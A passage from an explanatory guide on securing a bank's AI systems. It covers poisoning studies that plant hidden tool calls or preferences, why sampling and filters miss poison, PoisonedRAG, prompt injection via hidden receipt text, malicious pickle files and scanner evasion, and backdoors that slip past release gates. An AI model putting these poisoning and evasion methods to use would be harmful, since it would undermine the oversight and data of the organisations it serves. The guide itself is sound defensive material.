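Later studies disagree about whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to make hidden tool calls and found that the number decided the outcome. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that share mattered for a different kind of poison. They instructed a model to love, for example, the United Kingdom, had it write short, ordinary answers, and then removed every visible reference to the country. Models trained on the answers still picked up the preference. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

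The two findings may be compatible. Clean examples rarely involve a secret trigger, but any of them can dilute a general preference. If so, the thief's purchases at the electronics shop fall between the two cases, because only similar payments can dilute their effect. None of these studies tested the bank's fraud model, so the bank should not adopt any of these numbers as a safe limit for it.

### Why spot checks miss it

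Suppose a collection of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and reviewers read 10,000 documents chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

At two minutes a document, that takes one person more than eight working weeks. For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, reviewers would have to read about 120,000 documents, or two years' work for one person. Finding one would still leave 249 in the collection. To reduce the number of poisoned documents to 100, at which the attack failed in the study by Souly and colleagues, reviewers would have to read about 60% of the collection.

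The calculation also assumes that reviewers can recognise poisoned examples. They would recognise a page of gibberish, but they would have no reason to remove one of Draganov and colleagues' poisoned examples, which asks what an API is and gives the answer "A software intermediary."

Software can scan all the data, but it has the same difficulty detecting poison that looks ordinary. The NSA recommends anomaly detection before training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on a dataset in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned, and most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues' poison survived 11 defences that were applied only to the data, including one that used a language model given an exact description of the attack and another that had a model paraphrase every answer.

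Filters do better in some settings. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for training data that combines different media, caught 98.4% of poisoned examples on average across 19 datasets and wrongly removed 5.4% of clean ones. A text filter that did as well on the 10 million documents would leave about four poisoned ones and discard 540,000 clean ones. A developer with plenty of text might accept that loss. The bank could not so easily discard one payment in twenty, because its model needs to learn from honest but unusual payments.

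### Hashes, signatures and provenance

With provenance records, unlike sampling, finding one poisoned document can lead to the rest. If the record shows which account supplied it, the developer can remove everything else from that account, possibly including most of the other 249. The bank can also use these records before anyone finds any poisoned data, for example by listing the cards and merchants that contributed unusually many "honest" payments to last night's training. It could also cap how much any one card or merchant contributes.

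The records are useful only if an intruder can't change them undetected. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Each night the bank can hash the training data on approval and again just before training. If the codes differ, the data changed in between. An intruder who can replace the data might replace the stored hash too, so the bank signs the hash with a private key that it keeps elsewhere. The NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that organisations keep the history in a signed ledger that accepts additions but no edits. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the NSA advises aborting the run and auditing the database. The SOC should receive that failure as an alert, since it has fewer innocent explanations than a dip in the model's accuracy.

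Hashes also stop an attack called split-view poisoning. Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain expire, an attacker can buy the domain and change the content. The NSA and its partners say that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and in some cases only $60. If the dataset's publisher lists a hash for every item, the developer can discard any download that doesn't match its hash.

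A hash cannot detect data that was poisoned before the hash was calculated. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the edit before volunteers can reverse it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It advises collectors to randomise the order of their snapshots or to hold back recent edits for review.

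The bank has a similar weakness, because its model trains every night and customers may take weeks to notice a fraud. The bank could wait 60 days before labelling an undisputed payment honest, while using reported frauds immediately. This would keep many undiscovered frauds from being labelled honest, but the model would be slower to learn honest customers' new habits. The delay would not stop the thief at the electronics shop, because the thief's purchases are real, nobody will ever report them, and every hash and signature on them would be valid.

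Nor can the bank examine the text that its supplier used to train the agent's language model. The NSA advises customers to ask suppliers for assurances about their data and to be cautious with models that come without them. An assurance is weaker than a record the bank can check itself, and the supplier may not know either. Hu and colleagues, who also argue for provenance, consider it more practical to control what an agent does than to guarantee clean data. (Signing the finished model is a separate control, which belongs to MLSecOps.)

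The guidance suggests using speed to tell poisoning from natural drift, because drift is gradual while an attack tends to cause an abrupt change. That may help catch a clumsy attacker, but if a thief added two purchases a night, the change would look like drift.

### What a model remembers

A thief can try to copy the database that holds the bank's training data, so the bank encrypts it, restricts who can read it and gives engineers masked versions, in which realistic substitutes replace names and card numbers. The trained model may still reveal some of the data to people who never had access to the database.

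A language model has memorised a passage if, given the opening words, it reproduces the rest word for word. Models most readily memorise text that appears many times in their training data. An unusual string such as an account number is also at risk, because no general pattern predicts it, so the model can reduce its error on it only by storing it. If the bank fine-tuned the agent's model on old customer emails, one customer's details might appear in an answer to another. Removing such details before fine-tuning is the surest protection. Removing duplicates also helps, and the NSA recommends it for a separate reason, which is that duplicates can distort a model.

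Membership inference does not require a verbatim copy, but the attacker has to decide how small the model's error on a record must be to suggest that the record was in the training data. A stricter cutoff wrongly flags fewer records but misses more true members. The attack is a real threat if it can identify many members while wrongly flagging few other records.

Differential privacy limits how well any such test can work. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

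P[ *M*(*D*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ e^*ε* · P[ *M*(*D*′) ∈ *S* ] + *δ*

This means that adding or removing one person's record can hardly change the chance of producing any particular kind of model. A small *ε* means strong privacy, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. If *S* is the set of models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the data", the attacker's rate of correct identifications is at most e^*ε* times the false accusation rate, plus *δ*. With *ε* = 1 and a false accusation rate of 1%, the attacker identifies at most about 2.7% of members. With *ε* = 5, the multiplier is 148, so the guarantee is almost useless at the same false accusation rate.

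In the usual method, software calculates how each training example would change the model's parameters, scales down any change above a fixed limit, adds random noise to the total and then updates the model. The limit restricts how much any one record can change the model, and the noise hides most of the record's remaining effect.

The noise also makes the model less accurate. For example, to publish the number of frauds at a shop with *ε* = 0.1, the bank could add noise with a standard deviation of about 14. This would barely change a count of 20,000 but would make a count of 20 almost useless. Because fraud is rare, the noise would do most harm to the patterns that the bank most wants its model to learn. The NSA and its partners mention this trade-off between accuracy and protection from membership inference, and warn that privacy techniques can also require a lot of computing.

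Nightly retraining weakens the privacy guarantee further. By the simplest accounting, the *ε* of each run adds up, so a payment that stays in the data for 90 nights at *ε* = 0.1 has a total of 9. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with each run. The definition above also protects only one record, while a customer may have hundreds. The bank might reasonably start by sending shops only "approve" or "refer" instead of an exact score, which takes little effort but carries no mathematical guarantee.

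### The retrieval store needs each user's permissions

To build a retrieval store, software cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds those passages to the model's prompt.

The software that builds the store usually has permission to read everything in it. If it searches with the same permission, every user can in effect read everything, which is how the chatbot in Semenova's talk could reveal a colleague's pay. Suppose the bank's store holds its public refund policy and an internal memo saying that staff do not review refunds under £50. A customer asks how to get a refund quickly. The memo is the closest match, so the agent tells the customer about the £50 limit.

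The store should therefore keep a list *A*(*d*) of who may read each passage *d*, and answer a question *q* from user *u* with

the *k* passages closest to *q* among { *d* : *u* ∈ *A*(*d*) }

Telling the model to keep internal memos secret is a poor substitute for filtering them out, because a prompt injection may override the instruction but cannot extract a passage that never entered the prompt. Filtering before the search also gives better answers than filtering afterwards. If the ten closest passages are all internal, filtering afterwards leaves the customer with nothing, even if the eleventh was the public policy.

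The store holds copies of the documents, so it must also update its permissions when those of the originals change. Otherwise, an employee who has left the payroll team will still get answers from payroll documents. The agent must establish the identity of the person it is serving, then search with that person's rights. An email address is easy to forge, so the bank's agent should not look up anyone's account based on an email address alone.

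Access rights would have limited the loss from EchoLeak to what one employee could read, but they would not have prevented the attack, because that employee was entitled to read the documents that Copilot retrieved.

The bank also has to control who can write to the store. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each question it targeted. Each document only has to resemble the question closely enough for the search to select it, and then supply the attacker's answer. The attack takes effect as soon as the documents are in the store, because it doesn't involve training the model. If anyone in the company can add a page to the store, one stolen password may be enough to change the refund policy the agent follows. Limiting who can edit the store, requiring a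 second person's approval and keeping a signed history of changes would make that harder, and the history would let the bank restore an earlier version.

### Prompts and files

Customers send the support agent whatever they think will help, including photographs of passports and full card numbers. The bank can't classify this material in advance, which passes through a supplier's computers. Encryption protects the material on the way, but the supplier's software has to read it to answer. The bank's contract should therefore state how long the supplier keeps prompts and whether it may train on them.

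A filter can remove much of the sensitive material before the model reads it. It replaces an account number with a placeholder, the model works with the placeholder, and the bank's software puts the number back when it issues the refund. Card numbers end in a check digit, so the filter can rule out about nine in ten random 16-digit numbers, such as order references. Names and medical details have no such check, and a filter strict enough to catch them all would also remove facts that the agent needs. A filter that reads only text will also miss a photograph of a passport.

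Employees can bypass the data's security controls by pasting a customer's file into a public chatbot. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide lists unmonitored AI tools as a risk. The SOC can help detect them because it already sees which outside services office computers contact. Giving employees an approved tool that works well will probably prevent more of this use than a ban.

Incoming text can also carry an attack, and monitoring covers the rules for spotting one in a prompt. For data security, the main danger is that the text is later reused for training. If the bank fine-tunes a model on customers' emails or their ratings of the agent's answers, that material becomes training data, and the NSA says it then needs the same security as other training data. Otherwise an attacker could poison the next model by writing to customer support.

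### Logs

To find out why the agent paid a refund, an investigator needs the customer's message, the passages the agent retrieved, its answer and its use of the refund tool. A log containing all of this is one of the most sensitive data collections in the bank. Sending it to the SIEM unchanged would let every analyst read customers' messages and the retrieved passages, including passages they aren't allowed to open in the retrieval store.

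The bank can split the log between two systems. The SIEM receives the time, the user, the names of the documents and the action taken, which is enough for most alerts. A separate encrypted store holds the full text, and an analyst opens one conversation at a time by giving an incident number. That store should keep its own record of who opened which conversation.

An intruder may want to delete or alter the log. One defence is to give each entry *eᵢ* a hash that also covers the hash before it:

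*hᵢ* = *H*( *hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ* )

Changing entry 500 then changes every hash after it. An intruder with control of the whole log could recalculate them all, so the bank regularly copies the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators cannot change.

Retention periods are harder to settle because deleting full conversations after 30 days limits what a thief can take, but may also remove evidence of an attack that investigators learn of months later. The bank could keep the short entries for a year and the full text for a month, with an exception for open incidents. It should keep provenance records for at least as long as any model trained on the data is in use.

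The bank can put only hashes and record numbers in the uneditable ledger and encrypt each customer's data under a separate key, so that the ledger doesn't conflict with a duty to delete personal data. Destroying a customer's key makes their data unreadable and leaves the ledger intact. It does not remove what a model has already learned from the data, and removing that may require retraining.

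## How does MLSecOps secure a model from training to release?

The bank can start with well-protected data and still release a compromised fraud model. The software that trains the model may contain malicious code, an intruder may replace the finished model file, or engineers may release the model without testing it properly.

To help prevent such problems, OpenSSF lists threats, controls, tools and people for each of its nine stages. The table gives a leading threat for each of the first eight, with a control and an open-source tool. The ninth stage, monitoring, begins once the model is live.

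| Stage | Threat | Control | Tool | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | A design that leaves the model unprotected | Threat modelling | Threat Dragon | Solution architect, machine learning engineer |
| Data engineering | Poisoned data or altered data settings | Data checks, version control | Great Expectations | Data engineer |
| Experimentation | A tampered library or downloaded model | Approved sources, a record of every experiment | MLflow | Data scientist |
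| Pipeline development and testing | Poisoned test data or a backdoor in the training code | Code review, a signed reference model | Giskard | Developer, data scientist, test engineer |
| Continuous integration | A malicious package posing as an internal one | Isolated builds, dependency scans | Dependency-Track | Machine learning, test and infrastructure engineers |
| Continuous deployment | A swapped model | Signature and version checks | Sigstore | Machine learning and infrastructure engineers |
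| Continuous training | Poisoned new data or a swapped starting model | Data checks, a fresh evaluation | Evidently | Machine learning engineer |
| Serving | Evasion, model extraction | Access control, query limits | Foolbox, which simulates evasion | Machine learning engineer |

OpenSSF also assigns every stage a product security engineer, who reviews designs and runs security assessments. It assigns nobody from a SOC to any stage, even monitoring. If the bank copied the list unchanged, a 2 a.m. alert about a failed signature check might reach only the engineers who built the model.

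### From the plan to the package

In threat modelling, a team maps how data will move through a planned system and asks what an attacker could do at each point. *SecMLOps* uses a common checklist called STRIDE, which covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. When the bank's team considers tampering in its model store, it should consider that an intruder could replace a model overnight, and plan a signature check at release.

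An attacker can change what a model learns without altering any training records. OpenSSF gives the example of a settings file that makes the training software take half its data from each of two sources. An insider changes the split to 70/30 in favour of the less reliable source. Every record still passes its checks, so the bank should sign its data settings as well as its data.

Data scientists need sensitive data and regularly install outside software, which can put that data at risk. For example, a charting library they install to follow a training run could copy the bank's payment records to an outside server. Checking that library alone isn't enough, because it depends on other libraries, which have dependencies of their own. In *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance warns that one compromised package deep in this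 chain could affect the whole pipeline.

In continuous integration, software automatically builds and tests every change. Suppose an attacker learns that the bank uses an internal package called bank-features, and publishes a malicious package with the same name and a higher version number in a public registry. A badly configured build tool checks both registries and installs the higher version, which contains the attacker's code. This attack is called dependency confusion. The bank can prevent it by configuring the tool to fetch internal packages only from the bank's own registry.

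The bank's test payments should all be later than its training payments. If the two sets overlap in time, the model may learn about a wave of fraud from some payments and recognise others from the same wave in the test. It will then look better than it is, and may pass a release check that it should fail.

### Why opening a model file can run code

Saving a model means writing its parameters, and often a description of its structure, to a file. Many Python programs do this with a tool called pickle. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can import a named function and call it with any arguments given in the file.

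Developers find this convenient because it can restore almost any kind of object. But ordinary loading does not restrict which functions the file can call, so an attacker can name the one that runs operating system commands and have it download malware. The rest of the file can rebuild a working model, so the data scientist who opened it sees nothing wrong. The malware has the permissions of the program that loaded the file, which on the bank's training server could include access to millions of payments.

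The simplest protection is a file format that holds only data. A safetensors file, for example, lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers in the model, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no code, so the model's structure has to come from code the user already has. Some publishers ask users to download custom code as well, which brings back the original risk.

Converting an old pickle file to a safer format usually means loading it once, so the bank should do this on an isolated machine with no passwords or customer data. Even a data-only format needs a loader without serious bugs. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle models safely, cites a 2023 security review of the safetensors library by the firm Trail of Bits.

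A team that can't avoid pickle can scan each file before loading it. Scanners such as ModelScan read the file's instructions without running them and look for dangerous functions. An attacker can try to get the same result with a function the scanner doesn't recognise as dangerous. *ShadowPickle* (2026), which is about evading these scanners, cites a report of malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face that used broken pickle files. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so a command near the start can run before Python reaches the damage and stops. A scanner that fails on a damaged file may never report the command.

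The bank should therefore treat a failed scan as a failed check. Allowing only a short list of functions is also safer than listing every dangerous one. Since the bank trains its own fraud model, it can refuse any model file that can run code. Neither a safe format nor a clean scan reveals a backdoor in the model's parameters, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

### What a signature proves

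A signature on a model shows that the holder of a particular key signed those exact files. It is difficult to keep that key secret for years, and anyone who steals it can sign a malicious model. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. *ARGO-SLSA* (2025) and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describe its parts. The signer logs in with an existing account, and a service called Fulcio issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. The signer uses the key to sign the files, and a log called Rekor records the signature permanently. Anyone can check the files against the signature, the certificate and the log.

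OpenSSF has also published a specification for signing models. It works with Sigstore, a plain key or an organisation's own certificates. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a 2025 Nvidia article as showing that Nvidia signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way.

A public log may not suit the bank, because it would show outsiders when the bank releases each model. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a usability study of Sigstore, found that privacy concerns about the log, poor integration with other tools and organisational constraints hinder adoption, especially in large companies. The bank could use its own certificates and a private log, but it would then have to run them securely.

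Signatures help only if somebody checks them, as OpenSSF points out, and checks that they come from the right source. An attacker with an ordinary account can produce a valid signature. The bank's payment system should accept a fraud model only if it was signed by the training pipeline, not by an individual engineer.

The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. A language model often comes with a template that combines the developer's instructions and the user's message into a single text. If a publisher signs only the model's parameters, an attacker can alter the template without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that signing only some of the files was not enough to protect the running system. Signing the whole release and verifying it whenever the model runs prevents the attack described in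 the paper, but the paper reports that publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

Engineers may also change a model after its publisher signs it. Quantisation, for example, stores the parameters with less precision so that the model needs less memory. This changes the file's hash, so the original signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* calls this the "verifiability gap". The organisation can add its own signature to the quantised file, but it should first repeat its security tests, because the original results came from the model before quantisation. In *SecMLOps*, quantised versions of a detector kept 94% of the original's robustness to attacks.

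A valid signature proves only that nobody altered the model after it was signed, so the model may still contain a backdoor. If a thief's purchases poison the bank's training data overnight, the pipeline will train on them and sign the poisoned model as usual.

### Where the model came from and what is in it

Build provenance gives part of a signed model's history. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how software was made. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, an SLSA record contains the system that built the software, its instructions and settings, and hashes of the components it used. The build system signs the record. For the fraud model, the record could show that the bank's training server ran a particular version of the code on a particular dataset.

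This would expose a model that an engineer trained on a laptop and uploaded by hand, and help investigators find other models that used the same bad data. But an accurate record does not prevent a training run from being poisoned, and an intruder who controls the training server may also be able to falsify the record. SLSA therefore has levels. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the 2021 version, which runs from basic provenance at level 1 to sealed-off builds and two-person review at level 4.

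An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. If someone discovers a flawed library or a poisoned dataset, the bank can search these inventories for every model that depends on it. GUAC, another OpenSSF tool, connects such records into a graph, so engineers can trace a bad prediction back to a dataset or find every model they need to retrain.

Two common formats for these inventories are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX offers a bill of materials for models and datasets, but OpenSSF wrote in 2025 that it did not yet cover key parts of machine learning pipelines. OpenSSF also noted that the latest version of SPDX can record information about AI. The bank should test whether its chosen format can describe the fraud model before making the inventory a condition of release.

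An inventory may be incomplete, and listing a component does not make it safe. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that an inventory doesn't show which working session introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that Sigstore, SLSA and bills of materials do not record which registry delivered a file. They therefore can't by themselves show that a package came from the bank's registry rather than a public one.

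The bank can ask the supplier of the support agent's language model for a bill of materials and a fixed model version, then repeat its own tests when the version changes. It can also sign the parts it controls, such as the agent's instructions and list of tools.

### The release gates for the fraud model

A release gate is a check that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage. The check's results and approvals go into the model registry, a catalogue of every version with its hash, training record and current status. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) describes the same basic sequence, in which engineers give a trained model a version number, send it through an approval process and release it only if it meets the quality criteria.

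The bank could use six gates each night. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Gate | The model moves on if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Hashes and signatures match, and the mix of sources is normal | Stop training and alert the SOC if a hash or signature is wrong |
| Build | The approved pipeline used only approved packages | Stop and alert the SOC |
| File | The format holds only data and the scan finishes cleanly | Isolate the file and alert the SOC |
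| Quality | The model catches at least 84% of test frauds and holds at most 1% of honest payments | Keep the current model and tell the data scientist |
| Change | Scores at each shop stay close to those from earlier models | Hold the release for a person to review |
| Release | The payment system verifies the signature, version and approval | Refuse the model and alert the SOC |

Drops in quality go to the data scientist first, who calls the SOC if no innocent cause turns up.

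The release gate should stop an intruder who swaps the finished model file, as in the earlier example. But an intruder could instead change the training code so that the new model ignores fraud at one shop. The pipeline signs this model, and if the build gate doesn't detect the altered code, the bank has to find the problem by testing.

The overall quality score is unlikely to reveal it. Say the test payments include 2,000 frauds and the old model catches 1,700 of them, or 85%, including four of the five at the targeted shop. If the new model misses all five but otherwise performs the same, it catches 1,696, or 84.8%, and passes the 84% gate.

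The change gate has a better chance, because it compares the two models on the same payments. For a shop *s* with *nₛ* test payments, it calculates the average change in score:

*dₛ* = (1/*nₛ*) Σ [ *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*_new) − *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*_old) ]

If the average score at most shops normally moves by less than 0.02 overnight, a fall of 0.40 at one shop stands out. But an attacker could choose a narrower trigger, such as an unusual amount from a particular type of phone. If no test payment matches the trigger, the two models may give almost identical scores on every test. The bank can add tests based on known fraud patterns and its red team's attacks, but it can't test every possible payment.

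An attacker could also tamper with the test itself. OpenSSF describes how poisoned test data can let a bad model pass. It suggests running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its administrators should not be able to alter. The environment produces a signed record of the model, the dataset and the score, and the release software accepts only models whose recorded score is high enough. This makes results harder to falsify, but a score based on poor or poisoned test data can still be misleading.

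### People who can bypass the gates

*SecMLOps* proposes that both a data scientist and a security engineer approve every new version. For a model that changes every night, that would mean 730 approvals a year, most of them routine, and people may soon approve versions without checking them. The bank could approve routine versions automatically and require both approvals only when the code, the settings or a gate's threshold changes, or when a version fails the change gate.

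Gates are also of little use if one person can bypass them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* describes a user who has few rights in the data system but extensive rights in the release system, which let them change which model goes live. The bank should review each person's rights across all its tools together. Its registry should record every change, and nobody should be able to approve their own model or lower a threshold alone.

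The support agent needs a registry too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* extends version control to a language model's prompts and, for agents, to their memory and tool connections. A new instruction that raises the agent's refund limit should get at least as much review as a new fraud model.

### Going back to an earlier model

If a released model turns out to be bad, the bank can roll back to an earlier one in the registry, but only if it has kept the old file, its signature and the software needed to run it. *SecMLOps* also recommends keeping a "safe mode" model ready for emergencies, which gives up some performance for greater security. For the bank, this might be a simple model that sends more payments to staff for review.

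If a thief began adding purchases three weeks ago, the last 21 models may all have been trained on them, including yesterday's. The bank needs its data records to find the last model trained without them. That model will not have been trained on newer kinds of fraud, so going back further than necessary weakens detection. If the payment system records the model version with each score, investigators can find the payments approved using the affected models.

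OpenSSF advises organisations to stop anyone from installing an old and possibly vulnerable model, because its signature will still be valid. But a rule that refuses every old model would also block a legitimate rollback. The bank can allow rollbacks by issuing signed release orders, each naming the approved model and numbered higher than the last. The payment system accepts only the newest order. Order 812 can then restore model 805, but an attacker can't reuse the order that first released model 805.

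### Every retraining is a new release

A bank that retrains its fraud model every night cannot rely on the previous night's checks, because the data is new and a library may have been updated. If training starts from the previous model's parameters, an insider could also swap those just before the run. OpenSSF therefore advises treating every training cycle as a possible point of attack. It also says frequent retraining leaves too little time for manual reviews, so organisations need automated checks and a way to roll back.

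Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a slow attack. In the earlier example, seven undisputed purchases lowered the score for late-night payments at an electronics shop from 0.90 to 0.79. If the thief makes one purchase a day, the score falls by less than 0.02 each night. A gate that allows changes of up to 0.02 would pass all seven models, even if it tested that shop's late-night payments separately. A comparison with last week's model would show the full drop of 0.11.

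The bank should therefore keep some older reference models and a set of test payments that the nightly process cannot change. These become less useful as customers' habits change, so the bank has to update them occasionally, as carefully as it updates the model itself. If the model differs greatly from a reference model, the bank should investigate, though the cause may only be drift.

Some organisations retrain a model whenever monitoring detects a change in the data. An attacker might be able to trigger retraining by sending enough unusual inputs, so the data gate has to work as well on unscheduled runs as on scheduled ones.

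In ordinary software, a second team can sometimes build a program from the same code and check that the files match exactly. This is often harder with machine learning, because randomness in training and small differences between computers can change the result. OpenSSF expects that many pipelines will not produce the same model twice and suggests testing for "approximate" reproduction instead. A simple fraud model may be easier to reproduce exactly if the bank fixes every source of randomness, and a mismatch would then be strong evidence that something had changed.

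### What the SecMLOps experiment tested

Zhang, Jaskolka and colleagues present *SecMLOps* as a complete framework, with eight roles, security policies and controls from planning to monitoring. They tested part of it on a system that finds pedestrians in street images, using CityPersons, a collection of 2,975 training images and 500 validation images from German cities.

The main measure was the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that the detector failed to find. A detector can lower its miss rate by marking almost everything as a pedestrian, so the researchers averaged the rate over nine limits on false detections, from 0.01 to 1 per image. The results below are for pedestrians who are mostly visible and more than 50 pixels tall.

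The poisoning attack gave each pedestrian's label a 10% chance of moving to another object, such as a tree or a streetlight. The researchers also altered test images in two ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*ₓL*)

They set *ε*, the size of the change, to 0.03. DeepFool instead searches for a very small change that makes the model wrong.

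The defended detector combined four training methods. CutMix pastes together parts of different images, and early stopping ends training when results on images not used for training stop improving. Adversarial training adds deliberately altered images to the training set, and distillation trains one model to imitate another.

| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
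| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences reduced the damage from every attack, but they also led to 1.5 more misses per hundred pedestrians when there was no attack. Another comparison in the paper, apparently also without an attack, suggests that the increase can be larger. The miss rate was 11.3% with no defences, 16.35% with moderate adversarial training and 23.65% with stronger adversarial training.

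The paper also compares using all four defences with using only some of them. Early stopping and adversarial training together sometimes matched or beat the full set. The full set usually did better, but the bank couldn't assume that adding more defences always helps. Some of the results look noisy. The undefended detector missed 42.8% of small pedestrians under FGSM alone but only 38.9% when the researchers added poisoning, and the table gives no margins of error.

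The researchers do not describe any attack adapted to the defences. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, while their adversarial training used several smaller steps of the same kind, so the detector was trained on examples similar to the attack used to test it. An attacker who knew about the defences might use more steps or look for changes that the training had not covered. The poisoning attack changed labels at random rather than looking for the most damaging changes. The results show protection against some standard attacks, but not how well the defences would hold up against a determined opponent.

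The experiment also tests only a combination of training methods on one detector. It does not measure whether the eight roles, signatures, approvals or incident plans prevent attacks, so it is weak evidence for the framework as a whole. The researchers warn against copying their settings to other applications. A thief can change a payment's time and amount but cannot change every feature slightly, as the image attacks do, so those attacks would be a poor test of the bank's model.

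Their proposed release gate also needs care. It requires a model under attack to keep at least 80% of its normal performance. The original detector finds about 90% of pedestrians. If performance means that share, a detector that finds 72% under attack would pass, even though it misses 28% of pedestrians, almost three times as many as before. The bank should set its gate on the share of frauds missed under attack, which would make a change of that size much harder to overlook.

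## What should be logged from a running model, and can attacks be detected in it?

Thieves will still try to get past a fraud model that has passed every release gate, and the support agent will still read hostile email. The SOC can investigate only what these systems record. To connect the deceptive receipt with the £480 refund, an analyst needs a record of what the agent did between reading the email and sending the money.

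### What an investigator needs to know

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for telemetry. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its companion, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, cover most of the fields a SOC needs.

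| Field | Question it answers | In OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| User | Who made the request? | No field in the list for a model call |
| Agent name, ID and version | Which agent acted, and with which settings? | Included when available |
| Conversation ID | Which events belong together? | Included when available |
| Model requested, model that answered | Did the model change before the trouble began? | Included when available |
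| Instructions and prompt | What did the model read? | Off by default |
| Retrieved documents | Which sources could have shaped the answer? | Off by default |
| Output | What did the model reveal? | Off by default |
| Tool calls | What did the agent do? | Tool name recommended, details off by default |
| Guardrail verdict | Did a filter check the text, and what did it decide? | No field in the list for a model call |
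| Tokens used | Was the request unusually large or expensive? | Recommended |

With the default settings, the log would show that the agent used the refund tool but not how much it paid or to whom. The refund system has those details, and the analyst can match the two records if both carry the ID of the tool call. Tools often run in the application's own code, which automatic logging may miss, so the bank should check that the refund tool produces a record.

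The prompt field should hold the exact text that the model received, because the original document may not show it to an analyst. If a receipt contains an instruction in white text on a white background, an analyst who opens it will see blank space where the instruction is.

The two model fields matter because a supplier may not always answer with the model the bank requested. Willison (2026) quotes a June statement in which Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly switch from its Fable 5 model to Opus 4.8, and that its API would return a reason for each refusal. The bank should log that reason. The two fields can also differ harmlessly, as in OpenTelemetry's examples, where the requested model is "gpt-4" and the response model is "gpt-4-0613", a more exact name for the model.

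A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks a running model's inputs or outputs. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* registry has a field for labelling an evaluated answer "pass" or "fail", but it doesn't identify which guardrail rule was responsible. Microsoft's tracing software records each guardrail check as a span under the model or tool call it protects. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for the server-management system Kubernetes, would log which rule decided the outcome and whether it allowed or denied the request. An analyst could then see which rule caused refusals to double overnight.

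Token counts can reveal a problem before anyone reads the text. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* describes a hypothetical support bot that starts giving customers long answers containing internal guidance. A jump in tokens could mean that the bot received a large hidden prompt or retrieved too many documents. It could also mean that a customer pasted in a long contract.

### The schemas are still changing

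The names of these fields are not yet settled. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), published by an AI software vendor, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and that they had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry also says existing logging software should keep using the older conventions unless the user chooses the new ones. Two applications in the same company may therefore use different names for the same field.

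This can disable a detection rule without anyone noticing. If an update renames the field that holds the tool's name, a rule that looks for the old field name will stop raising alerts, and the SOC may assume there are no attacks. The bank should pin the version it uses and regularly send a harmless test event through every rule.

Security teams use the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) to give events from different products the same structure. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations that covers the model, token use and the role of each message, such as user or assistant. A copy of the schema published by lmodel shows that the profile extends existing records of API calls, data access and running programs, so an analyst can search for an AI agent's actions alongside those of ordinary software.

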